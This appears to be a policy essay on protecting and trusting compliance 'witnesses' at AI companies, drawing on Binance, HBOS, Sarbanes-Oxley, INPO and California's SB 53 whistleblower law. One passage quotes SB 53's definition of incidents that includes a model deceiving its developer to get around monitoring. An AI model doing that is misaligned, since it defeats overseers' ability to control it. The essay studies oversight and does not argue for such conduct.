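A compliance officer may also take part in the misconduct. In a 2023 complaint, the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, alleged that Samuel Lim, the first chief compliance officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, had helped American customers get around the exchange's controls, and that those controls were largely for show. In chat messages the CFTC cited as evidence, the officer responsible for money laundering reports complained to Lim about having to write a fake annual report for a board of directors, which Binance did not have. Lim replied that management would sign it.

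Lim settled for $1.5 million. Binance pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay more than $4 billion, and US authorities required it to accept outside monitors.

A second witness is useful only if they have a different superior from the first. Binance had two officers responsible for detecting crime. The second detected it but reported it to Lim, because there was nobody else to tell.

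Complicity at an AI company would probably begin innocently. Suppose an RSO approves a small exception in March because a test is late and the model is weak. In June the same team asks for the same exception for a stronger model, and the RSO approves it again. Refusing gets harder each time, and by September the officer can't report the practice without admitting to having approved it twice.

Companies can make it easier to correct a witness's past mistakes. The board could promise not to punish a witness who reports their own mistake within, say, 60 days. A new officer has little reason to defend exceptions they didn't approve, so they could also review their predecessor's rulings in their first three months and send the results to the independent directors.

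### Resignation

An officer who loses every argument can still leave. David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as a former leader of transparency work on the company's safety team. According to an AFP report carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社), *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), he oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches of advanced models. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

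Robinson published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He argued that trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and that these grow as the systems become more capable. He thought his colleagues were clever and well-meaning but worked too fast. He wanted AI labs to build layers of protection, as airlines and nuclear plants do. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

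OpenAI replied briefly that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The article also mentions reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between those dismissals and Robinson's departure.

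People tend to believe someone who resigns because resigning means giving something up. Robinson gave up a senior job to make his complaint, and he knew the safety reports better than almost anyone. But his complaint was about speed and culture, so a rival or a government that wanted to know whether OpenAI had kept a particular promise would learn little from it. OpenAI could also answer with one general sentence, since he had made no specific accusation that it had to deny.

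Resignation also removes the witness with the strongest objections, and the managers they objected to may choose the replacement. If this happens several times, the post will tend to go to someone who can accept the company's decisions.

US rules require a listed company to disclose whether a departing auditor resigned or was dismissed, and to describe any recent disagreements over accounting. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether they agree with the disclosure, and file the letter publicly. An AI company could do the same when a witness leaves, with secret details going only to the independent directors. A witness who left over a skipped sabotage test could then put that specific disagreement on record without having to write a general criticism of the company's culture.

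Such a letter is meaningful only if the witness is free to write it. Anthropic commits in version 3.4 not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. HBOS, by contrast, paid Moore to stay silent, and the public heard from him only after the bank had failed.

### Fixed terms, removal by the board and rotation

A fixed term protects a witness only if nobody can easily cut it short. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but the president can dismiss the director at any time. Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, has a single fifteen-year term. The president can't dismiss them, and Congress can do so only for a few listed reasons. They also can't serve a second term, so they don't have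 to worry about reappointment.

Fifteen years is far too long for an AI company, where a witness's technical knowledge may be out of date in two. A single term of three or four years would probably be better, with a year's pay at the end in case rival companies hesitate to hire the witness.

The most valuable single protection would be a rule that only the board can remove the witness, provided the board is independent. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board is a better starting point than most companies have, even if the founders and employees can together overrule it. But Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Honest trustees could still accept a chief executive's explanation of why the witness had misunderstood a test.

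OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he was back within days. According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, Altman's allies now fill that board. A witness whom only such a board could remove might be no safer than one who reported to Altman directly. The witness would be better protected if removal also required the consent of someone outside the company, as a bank might need its regulator's approval.

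Rotation is meant to prevent friendship and complicity, but its record among auditors is modest. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied China, where the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another after some years. Auditors demanded more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first, which fits the idea that people are more careful when a successor is about to read their files. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found, in a large set of American companies, that audit quality did not decline over a partner's tenure and that replacing the partner brought little benefit.

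The Chinese result seems more relevant to an AI company, because a witness's files are secret and a successor may be the only other person who ever reads them. But with rotation, every new witness needs months to learn the systems, and every former one still knows the secrets. Rotation also requires the successor to be an outsider. At Anthropic, each new Responsible Scaling Officer has been a co-founder with a stake of about the same size, and McCandlish's return to the post means he could be reviewing his own earlier rulings.

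If a company appoints several officers who report to different superiors, those reporting lines must stay separate all the way up. Anthropic lets staff send complaints to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but that executive and the RSO may both report to the chief executive.

### Deferred pay and personal liability

Deferred pay gives a witness a reason to care about what people discover later. British banking rules, for example, make banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for years and let the banks reclaim money after serious misconduct. An AI company could hold back a large payment until five years after a witness leaves, and cancel it if the witness turns out to have concealed a breach.

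Deferred pay is a weak deterrent to concealment if the witness also holds shares in the lab. Suppose the witness would forfeit $1 million in deferred pay if a concealed breach came to light, and the chance of that is 30%. The witness also holds $20 million in shares, which would fall by 5%, or $1 million, whenever the news came out. Reporting the breach costs the witness $1 million for certain. Hiding it costs $600,000 on average, because there is a 30% chance of losing both the deferred pay and the $1 million in share value. Without the shares, reporting would cost nothing and hiding would cost $300,000 on average.

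Personal liability deters compliance officers from hiding a breach much more than the threat of losing a bonus does, because a court can impose heavier penalties. The US Treasury accused Thomas Haider, the former compliance chief of the money transfer company MoneyGram, of failing to cut off outlets that he knew were involved in fraud. In 2017 he agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transfer companies for three years.

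Compliance officers object that liability drives good people away. In a 2021 proposal, the New York City Bar Association argued that officers who fear punishment for honest mistakes may leave the profession or decline to join it. The objection is strongest for the posts that most need filling. A careful person is more likely than a careless one to hesitate to guarantee the conduct of a company with thirty secret compartments. Liability can also make reports worse, because an officer who could be held liable for any omission will report everything, and the directors will stop reading the reports.

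The SEC has long said that its practice is much narrower than critics fear, and that it mainly charges compliance officers who took part in misconduct, misled the regulator or wholly failed to do their job. Lim falls into the first group, but an officer who reviewed seven compartments in good faith and missed a breach in an eighth would not fall into any of them.

An AI company's witness could accept liability on similar terms, for a false statement or a deliberate omission but not for failing to find something. The statement should be specific enough that a sensible person would sign it after reading the logs, such as "The sabotage test ended on Monday and the model began work on Tuesday". Few would sign "the company complied with its safety policy", especially if someone else decides what the policy means. The company should also pay for the witness's own lawyer and insurance, because otherwise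 only rich people could afford to take the job.

There is little direct evidence on how liability affects the supply of good officers. In a 2020 evaluation of Britain's regime of personal accountability for senior bankers, about 95% of the firms that responded said the regime had improved behaviour. But the survey came from their own regulator, and it did not include people whom the regime had deterred from taking these jobs.

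### What AI companies have adopted

AI companies have adopted more safeguards for outsiders and for complaints than for the officer who judges them.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Adopted by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection and payment | Strong: a randomised experiment in Gujarat | Partly: the LTBT approves Anthropic's outside reviewers |
| No shares or close relationships | Indirect: experiments on biased judgement | Anthropic, for outside reviewers but not for the RSO |
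| Separate posts for deciding and checking | Indirect: the same experiments | Partly: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides |
| Checkers outside the managers' control | Mixed: Boeing's reforms helped but left gaps in pay and furloughs | Partly: Anthropic offers a recipient who does not report to the RSO |
| Fixed term and removal only by the board | Case histories | Not in Anthropic's policy for the RSO |
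| Rotation | Mixed: studies of audit partners in China and the United States | OpenAI's 2023 framework rotated its advisory group yearly, but leaders could reappoint members |
| Deferred pay and personal liability | Thin: mostly surveys and individual cases | Not in Anthropic's policy for the RSO |

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rotated members yearly, which gave them a recurring reason to stay on good terms with the leaders who could reappoint them. A single longer term would have been safer.

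Anthropic could do the most good by appointing a designated witness alongside the Responsible Scaling Officer and extending to that person its existing ban on reviewers having shares or close relationships. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could approve the choice, and an independent director could set the witness's salary. The hardest part would be finding someone who understands a training pipeline and is willing to be paid in cash while their colleagues are paid in shares.

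## What a witness may disclose, and why a rival would believe it

Suppose a company appoints such a person. In March the witness compares two dates and sees that a new model began unsupervised research nine days before its sabotage test ended. The RSO rules that the early work was only preparation, and the independent directors accept the ruling. The witness still thinks the company broke its promise and has to decide whether to tell anyone else.

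### The lawful recipients

For a witness who works at Anthropic in California, the choices look roughly like this.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Legal protection for the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Overrule or replace managers | Probable, since directors have authority over staff |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Request an outside review; replace most directors | Unclear |
| California's attorney general | Sue over a violation of state law | Yes |
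| Federal authority | Depends on the agency | Yes, under California law |
| Press, public or a rival | Publicise the breach or respond to it | No explicit protection |

A witness's right to report to the trust is less clear. Anthropic briefs the trustees regularly, but its policy doesn't list them as recipients of noncompliance reports. Inside a company, California law protects a disclosure to someone with authority over the employee or to certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem, and a trustee is neither. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by authorising the witness, in writing, to tell the trust everything.

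### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbids developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by a "covered employee". According to FindLaw, this means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

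This definition covers roughly the same few people a company would designate as witnesses, but its limits are vague. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. A company could argue that its witness is not covered because the witness checks promises and does not assess risk. An honest company can prevent that argument by copying the statute's words into the witness's job description.

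A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nine days of unsupervised research would be hard to fit into that definition.

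The other is that the developer has violated SB 53, which is easier to show. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks. Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from the RSP, so a broken RSP promise isn't automatically a violation. But the bill also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's next Risk Report stated that the sabotage test came first, the witness could probably take that statement to the attorney general.

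The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the witness should warn the executives in writing before the report comes out. Executives who have read the warning will struggle to argue later that they honestly believed the test came first.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, even if reporting is part of their job. This removes much of the worry that a witness's reports would be unprotected because they are "duty speech".

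SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The developer must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone the report accuses. Anonymity won't help a designated witness much, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't expressly stop companies from trying to identify who used the channel.

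If the company retaliates, the witness can sue. For example, if a dismissed witness shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. These rules matter more than the state's penalty for retaliation, which LawAI puts at $10,000 per violation.

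The protection covers only employees. A late change to the bill removed contractors, according to a California Assembly analysis, and LawAI finds that evaluation providers are not covered either. An embedded evaluator from METR would have to rely on a contract for protection.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section like California's. The state's general whistleblower law is more useful here. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law and only one person is at risk.

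### What Congress might add

The strongest federal proposal is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025. It would protect a warning about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 victims. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the bill would also cover security weaknesses that could let a foreign state steal model weights, and would make contracts that waive these rights unenforceable. The bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

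In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch thought this gave it the best chance of a vote (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). It was still a proposal when they wrote in August.

Other bills could take protection away. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could leave a witness in California with less protection than now. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House released on 19 November, would let states go further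 than the federal rules. The announcement lists incident reporting, civil penalties and outside checks, but doesn't mention whistleblowers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Embedded evaluators have even less legal basis. Amodei made them one of five principles for federal legislation in November. Anthropic's earlier federal proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, is less demanding. It calls for at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. Evaluators would also be rated and assigned so that companies can't choose a lenient one, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors.

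Massachusetts may act before Congress does. Its Senate passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. But *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the House version has no such provision and that both chambers must agree on a text by 5 January 2027. Independent testing of models is also a narrower job than an embedded evaluator's.

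### Confidentiality, lawyers and money

Most witnesses will have signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns, so a former witness may be free to write that Anthropic is careless, but a confidentiality agreement may still stop them explaining how they know.

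SB 53 bars contract terms that would stop a covered employee from reporting to the listed recipients, but doesn't affect the rest of the agreement. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that is legal. California's general whistleblower law lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a witness whose evidence contains the training method would be safer relying on SB 53.

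The witness can usually leave out the method, because the two dates, the name of the test and the location of the logs are enough for an attorney general to start asking questions. According to the provision on Counsel Stack, officials who pass the report to other parts of government must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security.

Legal privilege also limits what the witness may disclose. It keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential when they are made for legal advice, and only the company can waive it. If the general counsel runs the inquiry into the nine days, the resulting memo will probably be privileged, but the privilege won't cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn* in 1981. The witness should therefore collect the dates before the lawyers begin, and keep their own record. A witness who is also the company's lawyer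 has professional duties of confidentiality to it, which is a good reason to appoint someone else.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in awards since 2012. But the SEC generally excludes people whose main job is compliance or internal audit from awards, because a company already pays them to find violations, and awards might tempt them to hold problems back from the company so they can report them to the SEC.

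Under the main exception, a compliance officer can qualify for an award 120 days after telling the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their supervisor. They can qualify sooner if they reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had done nothing for 120 days.

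Under the rule, a witness who told the directors in March could go to the SEC the same week, but would normally have to wait until July to be eligible for an award. Four months is a reasonable time to correct a set of accounts, but a long time to leave an untested model in use. For an award, the breach would also have to involve securities law. Anthropic's planned stock market listing makes that more likely, because a false claim about safety could mislead investors, but skipping a test isn't securities fraud by itself.

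### What Anthropic wants to know about its rivals

None of these laws gives a rival access to the witness's report. Yet some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals are doing. Appendix A of the RSP describes three situations, and in two of them Anthropic commits to delaying its work if necessary. "Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

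| Evidence Anthropic must have | What Anthropic then promises | What a rival's witness would need to establish | The rival's temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead | The rival has no such model and is not close | Hide its progress, so that Anthropic waits |
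| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | The rival's case is strong and its practice matches it | Exaggerate its safeguards |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | The safeguard exists and works | Exaggerate it, or keep it secret |

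Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It also decides for itself how strong the evidence is. A company eager to continue can nearly always find a reason to call the evidence less than strong, so good testimony from a rival would constrain Anthropic as well as reassure it.

The last situation is the easiest for a witness, who can examine one safeguard and report on it. The first is much harder, because nobody can testify to what a company will "soon" build. A witness could report the size of the largest training run, the share of chips that goes to research and the latest test results, and leave the forecast to the reader. Readers might still disagree, as METR and Anthropic did about how close Anthropic's models were to an early warning threshold, even though they had looked at much of the same evidence.

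The second situation is difficult for a different reason. The commitment applies only if every relevant competitor produces strong evidence, so one secretive company can keep it from ever applying. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of producing such evidence, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

### How far a clean report should move a rival

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is breaking a promise, and the company's witnesses then report no breach. How much this should reassure the rival depends on how likely the witnesses would be to report a real breach. The calculation below assumes that they never raise a false alarm.

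| Chance that the witnesses would report a real breach | Rival's estimate after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 88%, three officers acting independently | 3% |
| 53%, the same officers if one cause silences them 40% of the time | 11% |
| 10%, officers whom the rival thinks management controls | 18% |

In the last row, the report is nearly worthless even if every officer is honest, because the rival can't see that they are. What the rival can see is who appoints the officers, who can dismiss them and whether they own shares, so a company that wants rivals to believe its witness has to publish those terms, along with any request for access that it refused.

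### A signature with a penalty behind it

An attestation is a signed statement that a commitment was kept, for which the signer can be held to account. The best-known model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its periodic reports. Someone who wilfully certifies a report knowing it breaks the rules can face a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison.

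HealthSouth, an American hospital company, was an early test of requiring executives to certify company accounts. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, was reluctant to certify false accounts in 2002 but signed them. He went to prosecutors the following year. Five former finance chiefs, including Smith, pleaded guilty. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

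An officer who wants to stay employed is in Smith's position. Signing is the safe choice unless there is a penalty for it, in which case refusing may be safer. A penalty also lets the officer tell the chief executive that a lawyer has forbidden the signature, which is easier than accusing anybody. But Smith signed first and confessed later, so a penalty works slowly on a person under pressure.

A company that wants to cheat will try to keep its signer ignorant, as Scrushy claimed to be. An officer who has read only summaries for a year can truthfully sign "I know of no breach." The attestation should therefore list what the officer read, which compartments they entered, and what they asked for but did not get.

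A law also has to penalize false attestations. SB 53 caps its civil penalty for false statements at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, and the company pays it rather than the witness. For the smallest company subject to the law's extra duties, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A person who knowingly makes a false statement to a federal agency on a matter within its jurisdiction commits a crime. If the law required witnesses to file their attestations with a federal agency, a rival would have more reason to believe them than to believe a private letter.

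### An officer who reports to a joint body

AI companies could set up a joint body to receive each witness's report. It would tell the other member companies only whether a promise was kept, was broken or could not be checked, without sharing the evidence.

American nuclear operators created something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant. Its findings are confidential, but its ratings affect the plants' insurance costs. In 1987 regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the owner's top two executives soon left.

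Nuclear operators seldom compete for the same customers, and an accident at one plant threatens them all. An accident at one AI company would also threaten the others, but AI companies compete fiercely and would need advice on competition law before they exchanged reports about the pace of research. A rival on the body's board might also press for a harsh verdict.

The body appeals to an officer because it could pay their salary or veto their dismissal. It does less to stop a company determined to cheat, which could hide the work from its officer or leave the body just before a bad verdict. If the company left, Anthropic might no longer have the strong evidence that Appendix A requires, and Anthropic's own promise to delay would lapse. The penalty for leaving would then be a faster race, which may be what the company wanted. Leaving should at least trigger publication of the officer's last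 report, with the secrets removed.

### Interviews by inspectors

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Interviews need no new hardware and can reveal things that hardware doesn't record, such as why a team relabelled a model. Harack and colleagues also recommend combining verification tools, because each has weaknesses.

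Iraq in the 1990s and early 2000s shows that testimony from insiders can be valuable but can also fail. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq then admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents, and led United Nations inspectors to a farm with hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. Kamel returned home the next year and was killed. By 2002 inspectors had the right to interview scientists in private, but many scientists insisted on having an official or a tape recorder in the room. The scientists who denied that Iraq still had such weapons were largely right, but the US government did not believe them.

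An AI company can send a lawyer to sit in on interviews, rehearse the answers or choose who attends, though it can't threaten anyone's life. Inspectors should choose the interviewees themselves, and to do that they need to know who is in the compartment. Suppose three of the fifteen people in a closed compartment would admit a breach if asked in private. If inspectors interview five of the fifteen at random, they have a 74% chance of reaching at least one of the three. If they don't know about the compartment and draw five names at random from a company of 3,000, the chance is about 0.5%.

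A designated witness's register of compartments could be more useful to inspectors than the witness's opinion. Handing it over is also easier on the witness, who doesn't have to accuse anyone. The inspectors should interview enough people that a damaging answer can't be traced to one of them. The company must release everyone from confidentiality in advance, because SB 53 does not protect a conversation with a rival's inspector.

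### A statement that stops appearing

A witness could also publish the same sentence every month: "I have had the access I asked for, and I know of no breach that the company has not disclosed." The witness would stop publishing it if it were no longer true. Internet companies have used this device, called a warrant canary, to hint at government orders they could not mention.

In a 2013 report, Apple stated that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. Apple left that sentence out of its next reports. Journalists suspected a secret order, but the rules on what companies could publish had also changed, so readers couldn't tell why the sentence was gone.

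Accidental omissions cause the same confusion. If witnesses at five companies each issue a monthly statement and miss 1% of them by mistake, there is a 45% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of an undisclosed breach in a given month, and the witness withholds the statement in half of those cases. A missing statement would then mean a breach about half the time, which is enough to justify an inspection but not an accusation.

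An officer who fears for their job may find it easier to leave a sentence out of a published statement than to write an accusation, but the company will notice the omission as soon as everyone else does. Managers who want to cheat could press the officer to keep publishing, or appoint a more agreeable one. The statement should therefore carry the officer's name and the same liability as any other attestation, and a new officer should have to state whether they have spoken privately with their predecessor. If a statement is missing, the company should have a week to let inspectors in. An explanation alone should not be enough, because the company could always produce one.
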